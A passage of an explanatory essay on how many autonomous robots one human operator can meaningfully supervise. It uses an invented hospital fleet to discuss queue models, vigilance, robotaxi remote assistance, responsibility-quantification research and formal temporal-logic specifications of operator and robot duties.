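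The time an operator has left to watch the robots matters as much as the wait. The robot that bruised the patient's foot sent no request for help, so only someone who happened to be looking could have stopped it. With 12 robots, the operator is free for about 16 minutes an hour, or less than a minute and a half per robot. That time would rise to about six minutes per robot with six robots and fall to 35 seconds with 15.

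The model simplifies by assuming that robots get stuck independently of each other, but one broken lift can stop several at once and make the waits longer. The waits would be shorter if every request took exactly two minutes. An operator can also take urgent requests first, which makes the others wait longer.

### Why the real limit is lower

The calculation also assumes the figures of 28 and 2 minutes. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested how such figures vary, using simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. In each competition, eight people competed for prize money, each with 18 robots available. Olsen and Wood added the prizes because some of their earlier paid volunteers had barely tried. The simplest robots drove straight ahead until they hit something, a second type bounced off obstacles, and the most advanced planned a path around obstacles within sensor range. All three types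 had the same controls.

People kept an average of 1.5 simple robots, 2.9 bouncing robots or 5.1 planning robots active at once. When the researchers reduced obstacle density from 35% to 22%, the average for planning robots rose to 9.1 with the same robots and controls. Fan-out therefore depends on the place as well as the machine. If the hospital had measured its 28 minutes at night, that figure would be a poor guide to visiting hours. Equipment also matters. A smaller display, which forced people to scroll, increased the effort per interaction by 25% to 46%.

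Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by placing a robot at a random spot, giving it a random goal and timing how long it kept going. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. People saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, or gave the robots only short trips because they didn't trust them with long ones. A conscientious hospital operator would probably do the same, and so have less time for the other robots than the formula suggests.

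Interaction time isn't fixed either. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing a robot, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving it a command. The first two probably take longer as the fleet grows. If an operator with 12 robots needed one extra minute per request to work out where the robot was and what it was trying to do, the hospital's fan-out would fall from 15 to about 10. The average wait would rise from 3.1 minutes to 8.8, because each robot in the queue would wait an extra minute for every robot ahead of it.

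Some evidence suggests that this loss of situation awareness is the largest item. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, a course presentation, distinguish three reasons a drone waits: the operator is solving its problem, is dealing with other drones, or has not yet realized that a new situation has arisen. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added such waiting times to a simulation of one person supervising several drones. The number of drones the person could handle fell by up to 67%, mainly because of lost situation awareness. It fell by 36% even in a highly automated system where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, which is closer to the hospital's arrangement.

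A 36% cut would reduce the hospital's 15 robots to nine or ten, and a 67% cut would reduce them to five. Delivery robots are slower and simpler than drones, so the percentages may not apply to them. Still, the percentages suggest that a deployer will overestimate how many robots its operators can supervise if it counts only the minutes they spend on requests.

### Attention over a shift

Participants in Olsen and Wood's tests worked with the robots for at most two hours, but a hospital shift lasts eight. Research on attention over longer periods mostly predates robot fleets. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. After about half an hour, they began to miss more of the jumps. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it is a strong reason not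 to rely on people to watch screens where almost nothing goes wrong.

People tend to stop checking a system that usually works, a problem called automation complacency. In a flight simulation described in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), volunteers steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. They also had to catch whatever the system missed. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was monitoring did it well in both conditions. An operator of 12 robots is usually busy with one of them, and so is in the position of the volunteers who did badly.

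An operator also needs time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator, who had to resume control of an automated car when prompted, in non-emergency conditions. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and longer if they had been reading. A rule that allowed ten seconds would have been too short for some of them. These drivers were already sitting in the car with the road in front of them, whereas a remote operator first has to open a camera feed and work out which corridor it shows.

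None of these experiments tested a person supervising many robots, so the hospital can't take a number from them. But they make it unreasonable to assume that an operator is as alert in the seventh hour as in the first. Companies that run driverless vehicles take different views of how long people can stay alert. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, gives its remote staff 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility, which runs driverless passenger vehicles, has shifts of under eight hours and requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work.

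### Being called instead of watching

A person who only answers requests doesn't have to watch a screen for problems. In its letter to Senator Markey of 17 February 2026, Waymo said that its remote assistants work this way and are "not passively monitoring a vehicle or group of vehicles". The system assigns each request to a free assistant with the right certificate, who returns to the pool after an exchange that typically lasts seconds. According to Waymo, the car usually resolves the issue before anyone replies, and it can reject the advice.

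If the car is as independent as Waymo describes, a slow or absent assistant may delay it but doesn't make it less safe. Aurora is more explicit, saying that if nobody answers, its lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. But whether stopping is safe depends on the place. A delivery robot that stops outside an operating theatre may block a patient's bed. Safety also depends on the car recognising when it needs help and when the help is bad. It can fail to recognise bad help, as when a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

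Waymo reports 3,000 vehicles and about 70 assistants, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. This isn't a supervision ratio, because each assistant takes the next request from any vehicle rather than looking after a fixed group of 43. The 70 also include a team that responds to collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing, and the 3,000 include any vehicles that are parked, charging or under repair. Waymo refused to disclose its actual ratio of operators to vehicles, which it considers confidential business information.

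The quotient also doesn't show how often the cars need people. Human Progress (2026) infers from it that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input, which may be true but doesn't follow. If each request took an assistant 30 seconds, which is a guess, 70 assistants working without pause could answer 8,400 requests an hour. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour, so the assistants could handle a request every three miles. They could also handle one every 300 miles, with most of them idle. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the number of requests and the time spent on each.

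All seven companies in Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry withheld the number of requests for remote assistance. Their other disclosures show little agreement. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report by Markey's office, compared latency, the time a signal takes to travel between a vehicle and a remote assistant. Average one-way latency ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, though Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Waymo's signals took 150 milliseconds to reach its American centres and 250 to reach those in the Philippines, where about half its assistants work. No other company in the inquiry used assistants abroad. The report found no federal standard for any of this.

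The senator's office treats these signal delays of a fraction of a second as a serious danger. They would be when an employee steers a vehicle remotely, as Tesla's employees may at low speed. When an assistant only gives advice, the wait until a person is free to answer probably matters more. That wait averages 3.1 minutes in the hospital with 12 robots, about 600 times the longest average signal delay. Waymo wrote in its letter that the average time from request to response is "a matter of seconds", but gave no worst case.

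The letters also suggest that the work changes as the software improves. According to Motional, another robotaxi company, about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles, such as something parked in the way. The share is now about 6%, because the vehicles have become better at changing lanes and avoiding things. Once software can handle the common requests, the rest are likely to be stranger and take longer. Doubling the time between requests may therefore not let each operator serve twice as many robots.

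### Approval that no longer means anything

An operator with too many requests can leave robots waiting or answer faster. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes what happens when people answer requests faster than they can think them through. It is about software development, where AI agents write code, automatic tests check it, and a human reviewer must approve each change.

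Romanchuk and Bondar compare the rate at which decisions arrive for approval, *G*, with the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them, *H*. As long as *G* doesn't exceed *H*, the reviewer can understand each change and answer for it. When *G* is far larger, the reviewer still signs but relies on signals such as a green tick from the tests. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. This can happen even if no one was lazy or broke a rule. They think more automatic tests don't help, because they give a hurried reviewer more ticks to look at instead of the code.

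This argument is about software agents. The paper reports no measurements, and its examples are schematic and don't involve robots. Its basic claim is hard to deny, since a person with two seconds per decision can't check anything. The claim that verification collapses suddenly at a threshold is less certain. Romanchuk and Bondar say that the threshold differs from case to case and that their argument doesn't require measuring it. But shrinking time per decision is equally compatible with a gradual decline, in which a reviewer catches half of the serious errors, then a third, then hardly any. To find out which happens, a deployer would have to test whether its operators' interventions still make a difference.

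Robot fleets also have an advantage over coding agents, because a robot that is waiting for help sends no further requests. The hospital's queue can therefore never hold more than 12, whereas a queue of code changes can grow without limit as agents keep working while earlier changes wait for review. An overloaded operator will first notice robots standing idle in corridors. The operator will approve requests without properly checking them only if someone presses them to clear the queue.

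The fan-out formula itself can create this pressure. If the hospital's operator stops looking at the camera before releasing each robot, interaction time falls from two minutes to half a minute, and the fan-out rises from 15 to 57. A manager who measured only speed would see this as a great improvement. Waymo evaluates its assistants on correctness as well as handling time, which is better, provided that correctness is checked as often as handling time and affects people's careers as much.

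How long a check takes also depends on what the operator is approving. Romanchuk and Bondar restrict their claim to decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong. Freeing a robot from behind a trolley is seldom either, and half a minute may be enough. Sending a robot past something at floor level that it can't identify could be. If the operator needs five minutes to check a request like that, they can properly check only 12 an hour, while the fleet sends about 22 requests of all kinds in that time. Anyone who later reads the log can't tell whether the operator looked at the camera, because the entry is "approved" either way.

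Romanchuk and Bondar offer organisations three options, each with a drawback. They can slow decisions to a rate that people can verify. They can make someone responsible for decisions in bulk, such as a manager who owns the rule about objects at floor level and answers for its results. Or they can let the system decide and accept the consequences as an organisation, which gives up individual responsibility for each decision. A hospital would naturally choose the second for routine requests and the first for dangerous ones. If it chooses none of them, its operators remain nominally responsible for every decision without having the means to make it.

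### Starting from the response time

A better way to choose the number of robots is to decide how long a robot can safely wait, then calculate how many robots one operator can serve within that limit. Suppose the hospital wants help to begin within five minutes for nine requests out of ten. Under the queue model's assumptions, one operator can serve eight robots, with 9% of requests waiting longer than five minutes. A ninth robot would raise that to 12%. Eight is optimistic, because the real interaction time is probably longer than two minutes and the robots get stuck more often in busy hours.

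The hospital has 12 robots, so it needs a second operator for at least part of the day. If each operator takes six robots, the average wait is 0.9 minutes. If both answer requests from all 12, it falls to about 0.3 minutes, because no robot waits for one operator while the other is idle. A pool like Waymo's has this advantage, but whoever answers a request may know nothing about what that robot has been doing, and nobody in particular watches it between requests. Two operators who share a fleet therefore need a rota that assigns each robot to one of them for monitoring, even if either may answer its requests.

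It must also be possible to reduce the number of robots per person during a shift. Zoox, a robotaxi company, says that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if the load gets too high, takes vehicles out of service, brings in more people or moves work to another centre. When one of the hospital's operators goes home ill, the other could park four robots and carry on with eight. The operator must have the authority to do this without asking the logistics manager, who has a reason to keep all the robots delivering linen.

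## Testing whether the supervisor makes a difference

An operator with only eight robots may have time to answer every request and still change nothing. The robots may already be right almost every time, or their software may already have taken into account everything the operator sees. The operator then has a duty to oversee the robots but almost no causal responsibility for what they do. The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model is an attempt to measure how much difference the operator makes.

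### The operator's share of the outcome

The model relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. An outcome that anyone could predict with certainty has an entropy of 0. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for an outcome with two possibilities. In general, if the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*,

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Suppose that someone who knows what the machine recommended can predict the outcome perfectly. The person in charge has then added nothing. If the outcome remains as uncertain as before, the recommendation had no influence and the person decided everything. Douer and Meyer therefore define the human share as the uncertainty left once the automation's output is known, divided by the total uncertainty:

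share = H(outcome | automation's output) / H(outcome)

Suppose that when a robot in the invented hospital meets something doubtful, it recommends either stopping or going on, and the operator decides. The robot recommends stopping in 10% of cases. An operator who overrides a random 2% of its recommendations will stop it in 11.6% of cases (98% of the 10% plus 2% of the other 90%). The entropy of that outcome is 0.518 bits. For someone who knows the recommendation, the only uncertainty left is whether the operator overrode it, which amounts to 0.141 bits. The operator's share is 0.141/0.518, or 0.27.

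| Recommendations the operator departs from | Uncertainty left (bits) | Total uncertainty (bits) | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.141 | 0.518 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 0.722 | 0.827 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The operator's share of responsibility can be much larger than the percentage of outcomes they change. An operator who changes 2% of outcomes has more than a quarter of the responsibility, because rare changes are hard to predict and so add a lot of uncertainty.

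Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simplified weapon system that classifies objects as targets or harmless and leaves the decision to fire to a person. They assumed that the person and the machine each have their own imperfect information and want the same results. If the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, the person's share falls below 20%. If the machine is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. The result is the same whether the person has to approve each shot or can only veto it, as long as the calculation ignores time. So replacing a veto with an approval button does not necessarily give operators a larger part in the decision.

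Douer and Meyer take an extreme example from Horowitz and Scharre, in which an operator sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise firing whenever a light goes on. The operator approves every shot but contributes nothing, because the light is their only information.

### Mistakes that count as contribution

The last row of the table shows a serious problem, which is that an operator who ignores the robot and tosses a coin gets the highest possible share. The calculation uses only how often the operator departs from each recommendation, not whether the operator was right. Someone who overruled 2% of recommendations after spotting a hazard each time would have the same share, 0.27, as someone who overruled 2% by accident.

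Douer and Meyer avoid part of this difficulty by assuming, in the weapon example, that the person is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is and makes the best use of all the information. Such a person never departs from a recommendation without a reason. But if a hospital calculated the share from its own records, the result would include real operators' mistakes.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the predicted share with what people actually did. Sixty students in Tel Aviv played quality inspectors. They judged whether each rectangle they saw came from a batch of sound items or a batch of defective ones, which were taller on average. A red or green light showed an automatic aid's classification. Each student made 100 decisions with each of two aids, one of which was right 69% of the time and the other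 87%. Unaided, half the students could judge about as accurately as the poorer aid because their two batches overlapped a lot, while the rest had batches that overlapped less and could judge about as accurately as the better aid.

| Student's own information | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% |
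| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |

The students with poor information and a good aid should have left nearly everything to the aid. They overestimated their own judgement, kept almost half of the decision for themselves, and told the two batches apart less well than if they had always followed the aid's light. Douer and Meyer describe this as assuming "higher-than-optimal responsibility".

A second experiment, with 30 students who all had poor information, produced nearly the same figure, 43%. These students also used an aid that could distinguish defective from sound items just as well but flagged far more of both. It caught almost every defective item but also flagged 65% of the sound ones, so a red light was right only about half the time. The model predicted a share of 73% for even a poorly informed person using this aid, and the students' share was 85%, so their large share was mostly warranted.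 A deployer that saw only the shares could not tell that the students were making a good aid's results worse in one condition and had good reason to doubt an aid that flagged too many items in the other.

Across the six groups, the average measured share rose and fell almost exactly with the prediction (a correlation of 0.98). This is impressive, but it rests on only six averages, and the prediction was least accurate when the machine was much better than the person, which is the situation robot fleets are moving toward. The students also learned after every decision whether they had been right, whereas an operator who stops a robot unnecessarily may never find out.

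### An alarm the operator should always obey

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied the model to an Israeli dairy with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor reports that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports a full tank as empty. If the operator then presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk, and after about five minutes the production line starts to release a green product.

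The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty nine times out of ten. The sensors are far more accurate, with only about one false alert in 3,900. After an alert, even if the operator believes the tank is full, the chance that it is empty is 99.8%. Flushing a full tank costs 5,040 shekels on average, while a needless climb to look inside delays production and costs 750. For an operator who doubts the alert, the expected cost is therefore about 11 shekels for obeying it and 748 for checking it. A rational operator always obeys, and so has a share of responsibility of zero.

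Five people at the dairy judged three invented incidents. In the first, an operator flushed a tank that the shift manager had filled half an hour earlier, losing 10,000 shekels. In the second, a tired operator flushed a partly filled tank after enough time had passed for the alert to seem plausible, losing 2,000 shekels. In the third, an operator suspected a false alarm and went to look, but the tank was empty and the delay cost 750 shekels.

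The control-room operator thought that the worker in the first incident had acted mostly correctly and had little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor, quality manager, finance chief and a production worker all held the worker fully or almost fully responsible. The supervisor and the two managers were more lenient about the second incident, but the authors had changed both the size of the loss and the plausibility of the alert, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. Most of the five approved of climbing the ladder in the third incident, the only decision that was a mistake according to the calculation.

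The managers complained that the operator should have called the shift manager in the first incident, an option the calculation leaves out. But the 30 tanks produce 144 alerts a day, so a rule to call every time would mean about 3,900 calls a month to save one tank of milk. A screen showing when someone last filled each tank would be a better remedy, but the operator can't install one.

Douer and colleagues acknowledge that five opinions are only anecdotal, but they see a tendency to hold another person more responsible than oneself, and write that the laboratory experiments had found it too. In reporting those experiments, however, Douer and Meyer write that participants rated another person's responsibility much like their own. The raw scores were higher for the other person in every condition of the first experiment, by between 1 and 1.8 points on a seven-point scale. But the questions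 differed (one was about relying on the aid, the other about whether a human "remains responsible"), so Douer and Meyer rescaled the answers before comparing them. Rescaling can hide a consistent difference between the scores, so the experiments don't settle whether people hold others more responsible than themselves.

Other evidence also suggests that outsiders expect a lot of supervisors. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people hold these drivers responsible even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants thought that the supervisor of a supervised robot deserved more punishment than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. That is sensible if the supervision is real, but a supervisor who is only the person in the room with the light would be blamed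 just for having the job title.

A measured share of zero doesn't automatically clear an operator, because an operator who is asleep and never intervenes also has a share of zero. The deployer has to compare the measured share with what a competent, attentive operator could have contributed. At the dairy, even such an operator could have contributed nothing. If a competent, attentive operator could have made a substantial contribution and the actual operator made none, the deployer has to find out why.

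### Judging one decision

The ResQu share is an average over many decisions, so it can't be calculated for a single accident. It also assumes that neither the person nor the machine changes over those decisions, which leaves out fatigue and learning. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two further measures for single accidents. If the machine acted entirely on its own, as when a car brakes without the driver, Douer and Meyer set the human contribution to zero without any calculation.

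One measure concerns the information behind a decision. It compares the conclusion that follows from all the evidence with the conclusion from the machine's evidence alone, and with the conclusion from the person's own observations alone. If *D* is the distance between two such conclusions, expressed as probabilities, then

share in the information = *D*(all, machine) / [*D*(all, machine) + *D*(all, own)]

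This measure is 0 if the person's observations made no difference and 1 if the machine's observations made no difference. For the doubtful dairy operator it is close to 0, because the operator's confidence that the tank is empty should be almost as high as the sensor's.

The other measure is the nearest thing to an answer to the problem of random error, because it asks how reasonable the chosen action was, given what the person knew at the time. With *U* for an action's expected utility,

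reasonableness = e^(*U*(chosen) − *U*(best))

The best action scores 1, one almost as good scores nearly 1, and a clearly worse one scores close to 0. An operator who departs from a good recommendation for no reason would therefore get a low score even if luck prevented any harm, while one who acted sensibly would get a high score even if it ended badly. The managers at the dairy failed to give credit for acting sensibly when the result was bad.

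The reasonableness score depends on the units. Climbing the ladder was worse than obeying the alert by about 737 shekels. Measured in thousands of shekels, that difference gives a score of 0.48, so the choice seems defensible. Measured in hundreds, it gives 0.0006. A safety committee can use the formula to rank the actions open to an operator, but it should not treat the score as a measure of fault. The formula also leaves the original share unchanged, so a deployer has to report the share and the score together.

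### The capacity to respond

Averages can also make an operator look less useful than they are. Suppose the hospital's operator overrules one recommendation in a thousand and prevents an injury each time. The ResQu share is then only 0.02. A lifeguard who makes one rescue a year has a similarly small effect on the average swim, but that is not a good reason to dismiss the lifeguard.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* argues that ethicists ask too much when they equate responsibility with control, as if a person could always intervene deliberately and with full knowledge of the situation. It draws on the philosopher Maureen Sie, who compares moral agency to taking part in traffic. Road users don't deliberate over every movement, but they are still responsible because they can generally recognise the reasons that matter, respond to them as their role requires, and learn from praise and criticism.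 The responsibility of someone supervising a swarm of drones therefore depends mainly on their capacity to respond when it counts, which the paper spells "response-ability".

This suits a fleet of twelve robots, which nobody can control constantly. It also leads to practical proposals. A screen should show evidence for and against the machine's conclusion, along with the operator's current role, such as gatekeeper. Records should include the outcome and the reasons available to the operator at the time, so that a reviewer can tell whether the operator was overloaded or lacked the skill, knowingly broke a rule, or reasonably disagreed with the rule. The report is a literature review and calls its proposals working hypotheses, so it can't show that they work. A deployer could also claim, without ever checking, that its operators have the capacity to respond.

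The capacity is most obviously missing when someone has a duty but no power to fulfil it. Engineers call this a responsibility-authority double bind. If the hospital's operator must keep patients safe but needs the logistics manager's permission to close a corridor, the operator can see an accident coming, do everything the job allows, and still be held responsible for it.

### Four conditions to check

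An operator has a real role only if they have the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. This list differs slightly from the earlier checklist for software agents, which listed tools separately and left out competence. Tools count as part of authority here because permission to stop a robot is little use if the stop button doesn't work.

The hospital can begin by replaying 200 recorded situations to its operators, including 20 in which the robot's recommendation was wrong. Imagine that one operator overrules 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 9 of the 180 right ones. That leaves 14 errors where the robot alone would have made 20. A second operator also overrules 24 recommendations, but at random. This operator will catch two or three of the wrong ones, spoil about 22 of the right ones, and end up with about 39 errors. The two may have much the same ResQu share,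 but only the first makes the robots safer. (If a wrong "go on" can injure someone and a wrong "stop" only delays the linen, the hospital should weight the errors accordingly.)

If operators overrule wrong recommendations no more often than right ones, that is a sign they lack information. They may be guessing, or agreeing with everything, because they see only what the robot has already taken into account. The hospital can check this by replaying the same situations with an extra camera view at floor level. If the results improve, the operators were able to judge the recommendations, but their screen hadn't shown them enough.

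If operators do well in the replay but badly on shift, they probably lack time. If so, their errors will cluster in the busy hours, or the log will show correct commands that reached the robot too late. More training, the remedy a manager is most likely to offer, won't help.

Operators who still choose badly with full information and no time limit lack competence. Like the students who did worse than their aid, they may feel confident anyway. Douer and Meyer suggest continuous feedback on how accurate both the person and the machine are. The hospital should also repeat the test every few months, because *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns that people who no longer handle difficult cases can lose the judgement those cases require.

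Authority is the only condition that a replay can't test, because the operator may give the right answer and the robot may still keep going. The hospital has to test it with a working robot in an empty corridor, then check its records for commands that the software rejected or a manager reversed. It should also ask operators what happens to them when they stop a robot. If every stop leads to a complaint about late linen, they will soon stop robots less often than their job description allows. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* cites work by Sterz and colleagues that counts fitting intentions among the conditions for effective oversight, and a deployer can easily undermine those intentions by setting a bad target.

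Whoever can supply a missing condition should be responsible for its absence. The human-swarm report similarly proposes that responsibility should match a person's actual ability and authority. Under this proposal, engineers are responsible for whether the display shows uncertainty accurately, commanders for the mission's goals and acceptable risks, and the organisation for training. Operators are responsible for how they interpret what they see and when they intervene.

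If the operators fail the test for objects near the floor, the hospital can install the camera and test them again. If it doesn't, it should make the robots stop for anything they can't identify, send a porter to look, and remove approving such trips from the operators' duties.

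## Writing the duties of operator, robot and maker as a formal specification

The invented hospital's job description has one sentence about safety, which tells the operator to "ensure the safe running of the fleet". To hold its operators to narrower duties, a hospital has to write those duties down, along with what the robots and their maker must do for the operator in return. If it writes them in a language exact enough for a computer to check, it can discover that a duty is impossible to fulfil before it blames anyone for failing.

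### Who owes what to whom

Writing the specification starts with a map of everyone's tasks, for which *What's my role?* proposes a diagram. The team drawing it lists the people, organisations and machines involved in running the system, the tasks they carry out, and the things they use, such as warnings and camera images. The team then adds the earlier design tasks on which these depend. Arrows show who is responsible for each task, who uses the result and who takes orders from whom.

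The team then questions every task with a set of guidewords, much as safety engineers do when they review a chemical plant. Could the task be insufficient, misassigned, overloaded, duplicated or in conflict with another, missing, early or late, or incorrect in some other way? For the hospital, part of the result might look like this:

| Task | Who does it | Who depends on it | What could go wrong |
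|---|---|---|---|
| Signal for help | Robot | Operator | Missing: the robot has detected no obstacle |
| Answer requests | Operator | Wards, patients | Overloaded: several robots ask at once |
| Choose routes | Logistics manager | Patients, operator | Conflict: punctual linen against safe corridors |
| Report changes to the sensors | Maker | Logistics manager | Insufficient: the warning reaches only one desk |
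| Close a corridor at night | Nobody | Patients, operator | Missing: the manager has gone home |

The hospital should start by assigning the last task, because an operator who sees a corridor fill with patients at night has nobody to ask.

Going through the guidewords a second time can catch remedies that cause new problems. *What's my role?* applies the guidewords to software that predicts complications of diabetes. The software may give a doctor wrong or ambiguous predictions, and the usual remedies are for the doctor to question the patient, study the software's explanation or rely on clinical judgement. Each remedy is sensible, but together they lengthen consultations and may leave the doctor with more risk than before. A hospital would make the same mistake if it wrote "operator checks the camera" beside every problem in its table.

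The method has had little testing. Experts and peer reviewers have assessed it on the diabetes software and on a fatal crash whose causes investigators had already established. A deployer can still use it to find tasks that no one is responsible for, since this requires little theory.

### Fixing the words

A map may assign the robot the task of stopping for obstacles without defining what counts as an obstacle. In *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems*, Grimm, Hartzog and Smart (2017) offer a semi-formal language for settling such questions. It is more exact than ordinary speech but less exact than logic. Their example is a robot that patrols a factory and raises an alarm if it finds anyone except the security guard.

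A procurer, who turns the customer's needs into a design, lists the nouns and verbs that the job requires. The developer writes beside each one what the robot's sensors or motors will do:

| Word | What it means for the robot |
|---|---|
| Person | A person-shaped blob in the infrared camera's view |
| Equipment | An obstacle, other than a wall, that a laser at knee height detects |
| Security pass | A radio tag that the robot can read within ten feet |
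| Confront | Move within three feet of the person and ask for the pass |

The developer also has to disclose when these translations fail. The laser misses tall, thin objects and works badly in bright daylight. The procurer can then change the factory, for instance by putting thin objects in containers, or the developer can add a vertical laser.

Next, the procurer writes the rules that connect the words. The robot must confront a person after detecting one, check the pass, and raise the alarm if the check fails. Once these rules are written out, it is obvious that the robot will keep detecting and confronting the guard it has just checked. The procurer has to add the verb "track", and then decide what the robot should do about two people. After that, the procurer states assumptions, such as that an intruder may crouch and that the guard always turns on the lights, and describes scenarios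 with a measure of success. For example, the robot might have to detect 80% of intruders who enter, try to steal something and leave.

Grimm and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure, which call for different corrections. In a syntactic failure, the robot's version of a word doesn't match the human one. For example, people count a wheelchair's footrest as an "obstacle", but the robot doesn't. The robot that pesters the guard shows a semantic failure, in which the rules don't express what people wanted. In a testing failure, a necessary test was missing or badly done. In a warning failure, people did not learn of a problem they could have avoided.

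The accident that bruised the foot involved a syntactic failure, because the maker's update had changed what counted as an obstacle near the floor. It also involved a warning failure, because the maker's warning reached only the logistics manager. If nobody had tested the new software near a wheelchair, there was a testing failure too. The hospital would have corrected none of these failures if it had called the accident "operator error".

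The document is also evidence of reasonable effort. Grimm and colleagues explain that courts in negligence cases weigh a foreseeable risk against the burden of preventing it. A developer who has a record of a test for every word, the conditions of each test and the warnings that followed can show which risks they foresaw and what they did about them. *What's my role?* makes a similar claim for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It adds that engineers still disagree about good practice for machine learning, so a developer can't just point to a standard.

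Such a document can also hurt the party that wrote it. Once "misses low footrests" is listed as a known failure, neither the maker nor the hospital can plausibly call the accident unforeseeable. Grimm and colleagues assume that developers want to be safe and honest, but a less scrupulous developer might leave that failure out. Developers' tests of robots also prove less than tests of ordinary machinery. An engineer who knows how a steel bar behaves under a light and a heavy load can estimate how it behaves under loads in between, but a robot that stops for a trolley and for a person may not stop for something of intermediate size.

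### Two clauses in temporal logic

Even careful English leaves gaps. A rule that a robot "waits for an answer" doesn't specify whether it may give up after ten minutes. An author who writes the rule in temporal logic, a family of languages for describing how things change over time, has to decide. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) explains the two that engineers use most for robots. The simpler one, linear temporal logic, starts with statements that are either true or false at each moment. A formula then specifies which sequences of moments are acceptable.

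Suppose the hospital wants each robot to guarantee that after a request it stays still until the operator answers. Let *request* mean that the robot asks for help, *still* that it is standing still, and *answered* that the operator has sent the command that resolves the request. The clause is then

G (request → (still U answered))

G means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and U means "until". The formula therefore requires that, at every moment of the run, if the robot makes a request, then it stands still until the operator has answered.

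This contains a trap. By the standard definition, "still U answered" is true only if an answer eventually comes. If the operator collapses and nobody ever replies, a robot that waits patiently for the rest of its life has broken its clause. The formula would count the operator's failure as the robot's. To avoid this, the hospital has to allow for endless waiting:

G (request → ((still U answered) ∨ G still))

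The symbol ∨ means "or". A robot now fulfils the clause if it stands still until the answer or stands still for ever.

The operator's clause needs a clock, which linear temporal logic lacks. Metric temporal logic adds time intervals. With time in minutes, the duty to resolve every request within three minutes is

G (request₇ → F[0,3] answered₇)

F means "at some point in the future", and [0,3] limits this to the next three minutes. The 7 stands for robot 7, and each of the 12 robots has its own copy of the formula. Without the robot numbers, an answer to robot 4 would satisfy the duty towards robot 7.

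When each party has a separate formula, the same run can satisfy one party's formula and violate another's. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025) uses separate formulas for a robot and a person who place objects on a shared grid. The robot must keep returning to arrangements in which enough cells are full and no two objects touch, while the person might want a full diagonal. Some arrangements satisfy both formulas, and others satisfy only the robot's. In the hospital example, if the robot stands still for four minutes before the operator answers, it has kept its clause but the operator has missed the three-minute limit.

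Whether that makes the operator accountable depends on what the operator could assume. A contract in the engineers' sense therefore has two parts, what a component may assume of others and what it guarantees in return, which engineers write as

assumptions → guarantees

The operator's contract might assume that the camera link works and that an answer takes two minutes. If the link fails, that assumption is false, so the implication from assumptions to guarantees counts as true and the operator has not broken the contract. This is fair to the operator, but the patient is left with a broken link that puts nobody in breach. Each assumption in one contract should therefore be a guarantee in someone else's. The hospital's IT department might guarantee the link, and the maker might guarantee that the picture is never more than a second old.

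Each party must then be able to cope with the worst that the others' guarantees allow. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) uses a simulation to test whether control software chosen only for how well it performs its mission would break the whole system's requirement because it ignores how old its observations may be. A warehouse robot must reach a dock at the end of a 12-metre route within 90 seconds, while a worker crosses its path, timed so that the two will meet if the robot never gives way. The control software receives the oldest observations that the perception component's contract permits. If the maker of a hospital's robot guarantees a picture no older than a second, the hospital should likewise test its operators with a picture a second old.

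The two clauses still don't ensure a useful fleet, because a robot that never leaves its charger breaks neither of them. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, distinguish safety properties, by which nothing bad happens, from liveness properties, by which something good eventually does. The hospital has to add a liveness property, such as G (order → F delivered), which means that every order is eventually delivered.

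### A duty that nobody could fulfil

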